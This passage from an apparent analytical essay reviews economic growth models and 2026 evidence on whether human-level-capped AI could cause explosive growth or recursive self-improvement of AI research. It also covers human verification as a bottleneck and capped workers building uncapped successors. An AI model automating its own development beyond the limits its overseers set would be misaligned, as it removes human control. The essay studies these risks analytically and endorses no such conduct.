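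That arrangement could be very expensive, because chips run a model efficiently only when they handle many requests with the same weights at once. Patel roughly estimates that DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model, needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to run efficiently. He thinks one person running their own set of weights might need over 100 times as much computing power for the same work. A budget that pays for 10,000 identical copies might pay for fewer than 100 that each learn separately. Developers could avoid most of this cost if what each copy learned fit in a small set of extra weights added to a shared model, but nobody knows whether years of professional experience would fit.

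## Would automating human-level work alone produce explosive economic growth?

Even if a capped AI system never learned more than one person could, its owner could make as many copies as the owner could pay for. No economy has been able to do this with human workers. A country that saves more can build more factories within a few years, but each new adult takes about twenty years to raise. Many growth models imply that removing this limit on labor would make the economy grow far faster, even if no AI system exceeded human ability.

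Economic growth is usually called explosive when gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, rises by more than 30 percent a year. It now rises by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it every 23 years. At 30 percent, it would double in less than three years.

### Hanson's machine workers

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), started from a standard formula for what an economy produces:

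*Y* = *A* *L*^α *K*^β *M*^γ

*Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers and *K* is all other capital, such as buildings and roads. An exponent of 0.25 on labour means 1 percent more labour raises output by about 0.25 percent. Hanson then let machines count as labour. Employers don't buy these machines while they cost more than people. Once computer prices fall far enough, employers buy as many as they want, and population no longer limits the supply of workers.

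If technology improves at rate *a*, the population grows at rate *n* and computer prices fall at rate *p*, output grows at

(*a* + α*n* + γ*p*) / (1 − β − γ)

Hanson assumed that technology improves by 1 percent a year, the population grows by 1.5 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuously compounded rate *p* of about 35 percent. With exponents of 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for capital and 0.02 for computers, the economy grows by 4.3 percent a year. When machines take over the work, labour's 0.25 moves to computers and growth rises to 45 percent, so output doubles every 18 months. If people keep jobs worth 0.05 of that exponent, perhaps because customers like being served by a human, output doubles every 27 months.

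Nearly all of the acceleration comes from falling computer prices. If prices stopped falling, the same formula would give growth of about 4 percent, even with machines doing all the work. Growth would be that low because Hanson, wanting a conservative estimate, assumed that doubling every input raises output by only about 70 percent. He also cited his own projection of historical trends, which gave a median date of around 2025 for such a speed-up. Computers have reached common estimates of the brain's computing power, but the economy has not sped up as projected.

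### When research makes growth accelerate

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reviewed the case for explosive growth with two models of their own. The first includes research:

*Y* = *AK*^β

Here *K* is everything that investment can add to, including AI workers. Research improves technology according to

(1/*A*)(d*A*/d*t*) ∝ *A*^(−φ) × *I*^λ

The left side is the growth rate of technology, and *I* is spending on research. The exponent λ has the same role as it did for copies working in parallel, and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

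Suppose an economy doubles its research spending for good. In the long run, technology ends up 2^(λ/φ) times as advanced as it would have been. Doubling *K* as well multiplies output by 2^β, so doubling all investment multiplies output by 2^(λ/φ + β). If

λ/φ + β > 1

then output more than doubles, which leaves more to reinvest, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. From the work of Bloom and colleagues on the falling productivity of research, Erdil and Besiroglu put λ/φ at about 0.32. Growth therefore accelerates if β is above 0.68.

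Today β is far below that, because investment can't produce workers. Labour's exponent is about 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for capital, and adding 0.32 gives only 0.62. If AI workers can replace people, labour becomes part of *K* and β rises to about 1, because a second copy of every factory, with equally good workers, should produce as much as the first. The sum is then 1.32, so doubling all investment multiplies output by 2.5.

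By this threshold, growth would accelerate even if land and human-only jobs, which nobody can build, together received nearly a third of all income. But the formula assumes that plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another, which critics of these models deny.

The historical record gives the model some support. For most of history, more food meant more people, who had more ideas, some of which produced more food. Growth sped up until families in richer countries began having fewer children. In a 2021 report, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy argued that AI could restart this feedback. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's summary, he gave explosive growth this century a tentative 30 percent chance if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Researchers still dispute how reliable the figures for distant centuries are, which weakens the historical case.

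The condition also doesn't determine how quickly growth would accelerate. An economy slightly above the threshold could take centuries to reach 30 percent growth, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that the acceleration might end before then. Output in the model becomes infinite on a definite date, so some resource would have to run short before that date.

### Explosive growth without new ideas

In the second model, technology never improves. Output is

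*Y* = *AL*^α *K*^(1−α)

and *L* counts people and AI workers alike. The economy saves a share *s* of its output and spends it on AI workers, which cost *c* dollars each, and on other capital. Growth is fastest when a share α of the investment goes to AI workers. The number of workers then grows at the rate *s*α*Y*/(*cL*), and other capital keeps pace.

Erdil and Besiroglu set α at 0.7 and worked out *A* from American figures for 2019, when about 180 million workers and 70 trillion dollars of capital produced 20 trillion dollars of output. With those numbers, the growth rate is about 1,262 × *s*/*c*^0.7. It reaches 30 percent if

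*c* ≤ *s*^(10/7) × 150,000 dollars

They assumed that an AI worker needs 10¹⁵ calculations a second, a common estimate for the brain, and costs $15,000. That is a tenth of $150,000, so *s*^(10/7) has to be at least 0.1, which means a saving rate *s* of at least 20 percent. Western countries have often saved that much, and East Asian countries have saved more. The required rate is so low because an average American worker produces about $110,000 a year, so a $15,000 replacement would at first pay for itself within months.

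However, the paper's hardware figures imply a higher cost. By these figures, an Nvidia H100 chip costs $30,000, uses another $30,000 of electricity over three years and runs at 40 percent of its top speed. It could run about 1.6 AI workers, at a cost of $37,500 per worker. The saving rate would then have to be 38 percent.

Hardware has become cheaper since 2023. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a trend in which the price of computing power halves every two and a half years, and the table extends it to 2026. The result is a projection, not a market price. Demand for AI chips has grown enormously since 2023, and the model leaves out the effect of demand on prices.

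| What one AI worker needs | Cost at 2023 prices | Saving rate needed | Projected cost in 2026 | Saving rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ calculations a second | $15,000 | 20 percent | $6,500 | 11 percent |
| The same, including electricity | $37,500 | 38 percent | $16,300 | 21 percent |
| 10¹⁶ calculations a second | $150,000 | 100 percent | $65,000 | 56 percent |

Including other omitted factors raises the required saving rate. If chips and machines wear out by 30 percent a year, the required rate doubles. If new investment takes about three years to become productive, an economy that would have grown by 30 percent grows by about 19 percent. Some AI workers would also need bodies, and an industrial welding robot cost around 100,000 dollars in 2015. If every AI worker needed one, the original example would require a saving rate of 83 percent.

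At 2023 prices, explosive growth depends on optimistic assumptions, but it becomes much harder to avoid if costs keep falling. If an AI worker cost 1,500 dollars, explosive growth would require a saving rate of only 4 percent. Both cheaper chips and better software could lower costs.

Another objection is that an economy full of copied workers would produce more of the same goods and services, which people want only in limited amounts. Erdil and Besiroglu see some merit in this, but argue that giving everyone the living standard of their country's richest residents would multiply output many times without requiring new technology.

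### Tasks that resist automation

Aghion, Jones and Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". An AI could design a house in a second, but the buyers would still wait months for builders to finish it. As each automated task gets cheaper, more of the economy's spending goes to the tasks that people still do.

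How much this matters depends on how well abundance in one task can make up for scarcity in another. Economists describe this with a number ρ (rho), and the more negative it is, the more a shortage hurts. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated what happens if AI makes some tasks practically free and all the workers move to the remaining share *f*. Output rises by a factor of

*f*^((1−ρ)/ρ)

If a tenth of tasks are left for humans and ρ is −1, output rises 100-fold. If workers stayed where they were, it would rise only tenfold, as Amdahl's formula gives. The other factor of ten comes from moving all workers into the remaining tasks, but many would lack the skills for them, as many accountants would for plumbing.

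Such a gain happens only once, so it produces explosive growth only if it comes quickly. The table shows the gain and, in brackets, the longest it could take with growth still averaging 30 percent a year.

| Share of tasks left to people | Gain if ρ is −1 | Gain if ρ is −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 400 times (23 years) | 89 times (17 years) |
| 10 percent | 100 times (18 years) | 32 times (13 years) |
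| 25 percent | 16 times (11 years) | 8 times (8 years) |
| 50 percent | 4 times (5 years) | 2.8 times (4 years) |

Studies of the American economy suggest a ρ between about −1.2 and −0.14, so Erdil and Besiroglu consider −2 pessimistic. But those studies measured how easily firms replace labour with capital, which firms do partly by automating more tasks. The tasks themselves may be harder to substitute for one another than the studies imply.

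The gains also depend on the assumption that the supply of AI labour is almost unlimited. On the paper's assumptions, the AI chips operating at the end of 2025 (equivalent to about 16 million H100s) could have run about 26 million AI workers, equal to less than 1 percent of the world's workforce.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, used American data to estimate how fast automation might go. They call the scarcest tasks weak links because they limit total output. They found that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have. They also estimated that 87 percent of productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened if businesses had stopped handing more tasks to machines that year.

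Jones and Tonetti then ran the model forward, with automation producing ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where automation has been fastest, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only after machines take over the last weak links. Jones and Tonetti call their figures preliminary. They asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each year, a measurement they describe as heroic.

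Critics have mostly disputed the pace. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) uses figures from an earlier version, in which output was 4 percent higher by 2040 and an explosion might become visible after 2100. He attributes the disagreement between economists and AI developers largely to how seriously each side takes weak links. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13 percent by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then because he thinks automation will come sooner. In one of Hanson's examples, the share of job types done by machines rises from a quarter to three-quarters in four years.

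Erdil and Besiroglu also find that if automation proceeds steadily, growth stays slow for a long time and becomes extremely fast near the end. The two sides disagree about how long the slow period lasts, and past automation is a weak guide to that. The combine harvester replaced only people who threshed grain, and engineers had to invent another machine for the next task. An AI that could learn any job a person can learn would affect thousands of tasks at once, which no machine in the historical data did.

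*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) adds that weak links may make the dangers arrive sooner and the benefits later. Someone who wants to damage an economy needs to break only one link, for example by hacking the financial system.

### Thinking without hands

Physical work is the most obvious weak link for an AI that runs on a computer. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that machines find it easier to do mathematics than to walk or pick things up. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, studied an economy in which AI does all the cognitive work but people still do some essential physical work. If *b* is the share of income that goes to physical work, output grows at

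(1 − *b*) × growth of computing power + *b* × (growth of the workforce + growth of its productivity)

If *b* is one half and the workforce and its productivity stay the same, computing power would have to grow by 60 percent a year for output to grow by 30 percent. Growth could therefore be explosive without any robots, and workers would keep half of all income.

But Bara assumed, doubtfully, that enough cognitive labor can always make up for a shortage of physical labor. A better plan can help ten builders do more, but it can't enable them to build a million houses a year. If half of all tasks are physical and ρ is −1, unlimited free cognitive labor raises output fourfold at most, and only if every office worker learns a manual job. The economy could then grow explosively for about five years before the shortage of physical labor stopped it.

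A human-level cap alone would not make this problem permanent, because people can design robots and operate them remotely, and a capped system could too. How long the problem would last depends on manufacturing and on the price of robots. Erdil and Besiroglu list that price among the questions they could not answer.

### Checking the work

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the last weak link will be verification, which means checking whether an AI did what its user wanted. Automating a task keeps getting cheaper as computing power grows, but the cost of checking the result depends on human time. They note that the first popular uses of AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can judge in seconds. A year-long engineering project is much harder to judge.

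If people insist on checking everything AI produces, the time they have for checking limits output. Suppose a person needs one minute to check an hour of AI work. Even if everyone on Earth did nothing but check, output could be at most about 60 times what people could produce themselves. An economy growing at 30 percent a year would reach that limit in under 16 years. If checking takes six minutes, the limit is tenfold, and the economy would reach it in under nine years.

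People may also get worse at checking. Junior lawyers and programmers learn to recognise mistakes by doing routine work, so Catalini and colleagues expect fewer experts in the next generation if AI does that work. They also don't trust AI systems to check each other, since similar systems have similar blind spots. AI review partly worked in the translation of Bun, where the reviewing copies caught serious errors but missed 19 others.

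The need for verification might not slow measured growth at all, because companies that skip the checks save money while other people bear much of the risk. Catalini and colleagues warn of a "Hollow Economy" in which measured output rises quickly but much of it isn't what anyone wanted. Their argument is theoretical, and better tools could make checking easier. Some work is already easy to check. For example, a computer can verify a formal mathematical proof far faster than anyone could write one.

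Erdil and Besiroglu treat human oversight as one more set of tasks that AI can't take over. If oversight covers a quarter of all tasks and ρ is about −2, they find it quite plausible that it would prevent explosive growth. Under Conjecture's plan to keep a person in the loop, a capped system would be close to this case.

### Land, energy and regulation

Investment can't create more land or sunlight, but Erdil and Besiroglu reply that there is plenty of both. Sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy that people use, and towns and cities cover only about 1.5 percent of habitable land. Even if resource use rose in step with output, they see room for roughly a hundredfold expansion, enough for 18 years of growth at 30 percent a year. The hundredfold figure overstates the room for land, because much of the remaining habitable land is farms and forests.

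The speed at which an economy can build limits growth sooner than the supply of sunlight does. China grew about 10 percent a year while catching up with richer countries, and peaked at about 15 percent. Explosive growth would require the whole world to grow at twice that peak rate. AI workers could help with construction, but physical processes such as the setting of concrete would still take time.

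Governments could also prevent explosive growth by restricting how developers train AI or by requiring human supervision in places such as hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would last for decades in every country, because a country that ignored them could become far richer and better armed. They note that England banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s. Smugglers got around the bans, and Parliament had repealed them by the 1840s. But those bans were meant to keep the technology from foreigners, and England used it freely at home. Nuclear power fits their view less well, because rules have held it back in many countries that badly wanted energy.

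Erdil and Besiroglu rate regulation, scarce resources, slow automation and unreliable AI as each "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth, which on their scale means a chance of 10 to 33 percent. They also think it "unlikely" that official statistics would miss such growth. If each of these five problems had a 20 percent chance and they were all independent, the chance of avoiding them all would be only 33 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the problems are not independent, because an AI workforce good enough to get around one obstacle would probably get around others. Overall, they consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not, provided that AI can do nearly all work.

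### What would happen to wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what people would earn once AI can do every job. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, must expand for the economy to keep growing, while supplementary work, such as crafts and live performance, need not. In the paper, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, but some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

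Each worker is then worth the computing power that it would take to replace them. If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the economy's computing power and *H* is the computing power needed to do what all its people do. A translator whose hour of work would take 20 dollars of computing earns 20 dollars an hour, because no employer would pay more. *H* stays fixed while *Q* keeps growing, so labour's share of income falls towards zero, and almost everything goes to the owners of computers.

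Total wages nevertheless end up higher than before AI. Restrepo explains this by imagining that some workers set up a zone without AI, where they would produce as much as they did before. If they choose to work in the AI economy instead, it must pay them at least that much on average. Individual workers can still lose a lot. A surgeon is well paid partly because surgeons are scarce, and her pay could drop suddenly once AI can do the last part of her job.

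The argument fails if people need something scarce besides computing power, such as land, because the AI economy could outbid the zone for it. Hanson assumes diminishing returns, which has much the same effect as a shortage of land, and in his model wages eventually fall about as fast as computer prices. People could still become richer if they owned a share of the machines.

In Restrepo's model, output grows as fast as computing power, or faster if AI also does research. With the estimate of 0.32 for returns to research, a 30 percent rise in computing power would raise output by about 40 percent. Restrepo finds no runaway explosion, but he takes the growth of computing power as given. In Erdil and Besiroglu's models, a richer economy buys more computing power.

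### What a human-level cap would allow

The models differ in how much work AI has to take over.

| Model | Work that AI has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Nearly all work | Output doubles every 18 to 27 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, with research | Most work, including research | Growth keeps accelerating |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, without new ideas | All work, cheaply | Steady growth above 30 percent |
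| Jones and Tonetti | Every task, down to the last weak link | Infinite income around 2060 in the fast case |
| Restrepo | All bottleneck work, including physical work | Growth at least as fast as that of computing power |
| Bara | Cognitive work only | Growth at a fraction of the rate for computing power |

None of them requires AI to do anything that people can't do. The calculation with 15,000-dollar workers assumes each is as productive as an average American worker, so a cap at the level of a competent professional in each occupation would be high enough. A cap at the level of a median adult would be too low, because surgery and chip design would remain weak links. Capping each system at one named person's level would work if developers built different systems for different jobs.

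A human-level cap doesn't limit efficiency, so capped workers could keep getting cheaper. But enforcing the cap may be expensive. If recording and checking every step of a system's reasoning took ten times as much computing power, the 15,000-dollar worker would cost 150,000 dollars, and the economy would have to save its entire output to grow by 30 percent.

The models also assume that owners can make as many copies as they can afford and let them work unsupervised. Conjecture's 2023 design ruled out autonomous agents, so it does not meet that condition. A capped system therefore might not produce explosive growth even if it were capable enough to do so.

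Erdil and Besiroglu treat the economic value of superhuman intelligence as an open question, asking how much more a person would be worth with a brain ten times as large or as fast. Their rough guess, which they admit may be naive, is that a brain twice as large would be four times as valuable. If so, a developer with ten times the chips needed for one capped system could build either one uncapped system worth 100 times as much or ten capped copies worth ten times as much in total.

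## Could human-level AI researchers speed up AI progress by themselves?

AI workers that only think can speed up just part of the economy, because it also needs land, concrete and manual labour. Research on AI software needs far less of these. Researchers think, write code and run experiments on computers, and an AI capped at human level could do all of that inside a data centre. It would also be improving the software it runs on.

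Suppose a company's chips run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher capped at human level, and after a year the copies find a way to run on half as much computing power. The company can then run 20,000 copies on the same chips, or 10,000 at twice the speed, and have them look for further efficiency gains. The copies' efficiency (how much work they do per unit of computing power) has improved, but their capability (which tasks they can do) hasn't changed, so a cap on capability doesn't stop this loop.

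The loop may still slow down, because savings get harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. If copies do all the research and don't get in each other's way, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates *r* at 1.07, with a 95 percent range from 0.45 to 2.52. The table shows what those values imply if the first doubling takes a year.

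| *r* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 28 months | 65 months | 2,048 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.07 | 11.5 months | 11 months | 8 months |
| 2.52 | 7.9 months | 5.2 months | 8 days |

The last row is probably impossible in practice. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the time needed to go once around the loop as a neglected limit, and concludes that progress can't run away to infinity unless that time rapidly approaches zero. If training and testing new software took at least three months, efficiency could double at most four times a year. That would still multiply the number of copies by 16 every year until the savings ran out. They must run out eventually, because a mind of a given ability needs some computing power.

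### A thousand students and one Alec Radford

The table assumes that copies can do every part of the research. Many growth models go further and assume that enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. Tadepalli, of the research institute GovAI, points out that some number of first-year computing students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He considers that implausible, and his model drops the assumption.

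In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks. AI can do a share α of them, and only people can do the rest. The company has *L* human researchers and AI labour *X*, which is its computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its software, counted in researchers. AI technology *A* improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = δ*R*^λ *A*^(1−β)

where *R* is research capacity, δ is a constant, λ is the familiar loss from parallel work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. AI developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data, for example, and they can't make that gain twice.

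Two limits apply to research capacity:

*R* ≤ *L* + *X*

*R* ≤ *L* / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

The first means that a company can't do more research than its people and AI labour can supply together. The second comes from the tasks that only people can do. Here σ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well doing more of one task makes up for a shortage of another. At 0, doing more doesn't help at all. Tadepalli uses 0.61, which gives the research capacities below, as multiples of what the human staff could do alone.

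| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times the human staff | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90 percent | 11 | 68 | 207 | 366 |
| 99 percent | 11 | 101 | 959 | 134,000 |
| All | 11 | 101 | 1,001 | No limit |

When AI can do half the tasks, AI labour equal to ten times the human staff produces about two-thirds of the possible gain, and a hundred times produces about nine-tenths. Once AI can do nearly all the tasks, the company gains little from further automation until it has more AI labour. For example, with ten times as much AI labour as human staff, automating 100 percent of tasks instead of 90 percent makes almost no difference.

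Tadepalli wanted to know when AI progress would keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and a fixed human staff, which he calls a software-driven intelligence explosion. He assumes that efficiency grows in proportion to *A*^η and that the share of tasks left to people shrinks in proportion to *A*^(−μ). An explosion then requires both

λη > β

and

λμ > (1 − σ)β

Progress on one condition can't replace progress on the other. If only the first holds, copies multiply quickly, but their work has to wait for people. If only the second holds, AI takes over more tasks, but the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour across them.

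### Freezing capability

A cap's effect on this loop depends on where it stops automation. Suppose AI is capped at the level of a competent software engineer, who can write and test code but can't choose which ideas deserve a large experiment. The share of tasks that AI can do then stops rising at, say, 90 percent. Research capacity can't exceed 366 times that of the human staff, however cheap the copies become. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress eventually slows and there is no explosion. Conjecture's person in the loop would have a similar effect, because people would still do some tasks however capable the system was.

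But if λ is 0.5, 366 times the human staff's research capacity would at first make AI technology improve up to 19 times as fast, and a company could make many years' worth of ordinary progress before the slowdown mattered. The ceiling is also very uncertain, because nobody has measured σ for AI research and Tadepalli borrowed his value from models of the whole economy. Across the range he considers, the ceiling runs from 10 times the human staff's capacity if σ is 0 to about 760,000 times if σ is 0.83.

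Capping AI at the level of the best AI researchers imposes no such ceiling. People do every task in AI research today, so systems that match the best researchers could do all of it. That removes the second limit and leaves only the efficiency condition. Tadepalli warns that his model is unsuited to full automation because it always leaves some tasks to people. But his efficiency condition is essentially the one used in earlier studies that assumed fully automated research from the start.

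Under such a cap, any explosion would be in the number of AIs, not in their intelligence. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu make this distinction in a footnote to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If algorithms improve explosively, the number of AIs grows at least as fast, but their intelligence does so only if it keeps rising with the effective computing power used in training. A developer who enforces a cap prevents intelligence from continuing to rise in this way.

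### Is efficiency improving fast enough?

Tadepalli got his central estimate of *r* by comparing two growth rates. He estimates that AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff at leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first rate (0.92) by that of the second (0.86) gives 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1.

The first of those rates is an average of four measurements that differ widely. The most relevant to the loop is the fall in the computing power required for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, which on its own would give an *r* of about 1.36. Another counts only improvements that work equally well in small and large models, and would give about 0.1. Published falls in price are much larger, between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, but they also include cheaper hardware and other savings that wouldn't be available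 to the loop when the chips stay the same.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the ranges in the published evidence. Capability improved fast enough in 85 percent of them, efficiency in 56 percent and both in 49 percent. He stresses that the data are too poor to treat 49 percent as the probability of an explosion. Still, if the workforce's capability were frozen at full automation, only the 56 percent would matter, so the freeze wouldn't make an explosion any less likely in his model.

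His model may even suit capped systems better than uncapped ones. He counts better work on a task as a gain in efficiency, and he leaves out an explosion driven by AIs that choose research directions better than any person could, which a cap would prevent anyway. But some past efficiency gains came from distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. A developer who never built anything above the cap would have no stronger model to imitate.

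Tadepalli argues that policymakers who want to slow AI down should limit efficiency before capability, because efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck. At his central estimate, lowering the returns to efficiency research by 6 percent would be enough to prevent an explosion. A human-level cap limits capability but not efficiency.

### Waiting for experiments

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which he names as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. An idea that works in a small model often fails in a large one, so researchers have to test it at scale. Adding ten thousand AI researchers doesn't increase the supply of chips, and running them uses chips that could have run experiments.

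Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how much this matters. In their model, algorithms improve at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = θ*A*^φ *F*(*K*, *L*)^λ

Here *K* is the computing power available for research, *L* counts human and AI researchers together, and *F* combines the two into research effort. This σ differs from the earlier one and measures how well researchers can replace computing power. If it is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a large enough workforce can make up for a shortage of chips by designing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the supply of chips limits research effort no matter how many researchers there are.

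If σ is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ > 1, which other researchers have found possible. If σ is below 1, it requires φ > 1, which would mean that ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve and that even a fixed human staff could cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, so in practice a software-only explosion needs a σ of at least about 1.

One estimate of σ uses the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies used much more of it per employee, as we would expect if they could easily substitute it for researchers. On this reading, σ is 2.58, which means chips and researchers are strong substitutes.

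The second version counts experiments instead of computing power. As the leading models grow, an experiment close to their size costs more, even if each calculation costs less. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ were 0, experiments and researchers would be perfect complements.

The two results lead to very different predictions. If a company suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers but the same number of chips, its research effort would rise about 330-fold with a σ of 2.58 and equal weight on both inputs, but wouldn't rise at all with a σ of 0.

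The evidence doesn't settle which estimate is right. It consists of 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu took OpenAI's 2024 split of computing power between research and training and applied it to every company in every year. They admit that this amounts to assuming a constant number of frontier experiments, so the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first uses better data, but adjusting for the size of the leading models shouldn't have changed the answer if that estimate were correctly specified.

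A capped workforce might escape this bottleneck for a while. Whitfill and Wu studied companies whose models kept growing, which made each full-sized experiment more expensive. If a developer instead holds ability fixed, the same system takes less computing power to train as its software improves, so the same chips can run more full-sized experiments. If experiments multiplied as fast as copies did, they would no longer be the scarce input, even with a σ of 0. The developer would lose this advantage as soon as it tried to build a bigger system.

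Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, debated the same bottleneck with Patel in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032* (2026). Patel asked why AI progress has had to wait for more chips each time if breakthroughs depend on intelligence. Greenblatt gave the example of training models to reason step by step. He thought researchers could probably have got interesting results from it with GPT-3, years before they did, but it depended on many small technical choices that nobody had yet worked out. If he is right, more researchers could have made that advance sooner with the chips available at the time.

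The supply of chips could also grow. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add a second feedback loop, in which higher output funds more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to runaway growth within six years.

### What companies measured in 2026

Measurements from inside AI companies are more direct, but all of them are of uncapped systems. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning does under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the time people spend on it and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings and published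 only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

If AI could do exactly 26 percent of the tasks and none of the others, Tadepalli's second limit would allow research capacity to rise about 2.2-fold. The index doesn't measure such a clean split, though, because Claude still needs supervision in the work it leads, and people use it in much of the rest. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, since Claude writes code faster than people can read it.

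The share of work that AI leads is also a poor guide to how fast AI improves. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the pace of progress. Rodriguez describes it in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, Anthropic did not believe its models had reached this threshold, and in September it still found no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI.

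Later evidence has superseded that finding. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent range 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. For well-defined tasks, METR itself estimated about double the earlier pace, but possibly as little as 1.3 times or as much as 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI.

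Caution is warranted because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR also discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

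METR also disagreed with Anthropic about the company's July models. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for doubled progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner and Beacon Bot, 2026) points out that the company based this claim on what it expects from future models. On 9 November, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

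Doubled progress is still far from a self-sustaining loop. Anthropic kept adding chips and staff throughout, whereas Tadepalli's explosion has to continue without more of either. In July 2026 the economist Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues, including Whitfill, judged in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the loops were not yet self-sustaining. METR's later finding doesn't contradict them, because it concerns the speed of progress. Cunningham and Whitfill warned in a commentary published by METR (2026) that people define "recursive self-improvement" very differently, which has caused a lot of confusion.

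Faster workers don't speed up progress by the same factor either. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that they were up to 12 times as productive with the newest internal model as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, according to Infobae. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that making researchers work five times as fast would double the pace of progress. Anthropic thought doubling it would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or roughly a 40-fold gain by Redwood's estimate.

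None of this evidence isolates the effect of efficiency. The Indian Express reports that employees had claimed half as large a gain a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. If the polls are at all reliable, much of the improvement came from a better model. A company that had stopped at Mythos 5's level could have run more copies as they got cheaper, but its researchers would have missed that second doubling.

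### Building something above the cap

Greenblatt counts a little over three years from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos 5, and about five from GPT-3. Human researchers led nearly all of that work. Bostrom's point about indirect reach implies that AI workers capped at human level could continue it if they could do what those researchers did, and that the system they built needn't have a cap.

Greenblatt's median guess is that once AIs roughly match the top human experts in research, which he thinks might happen around 2030 or 2031, they would make four or five years' worth of progress in one year. His estimate is for uncapped systems, which get smarter as they go, so AIs held at their initial level would probably make slower progress. But his loop needs only human-level ability to start. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its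 own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet".

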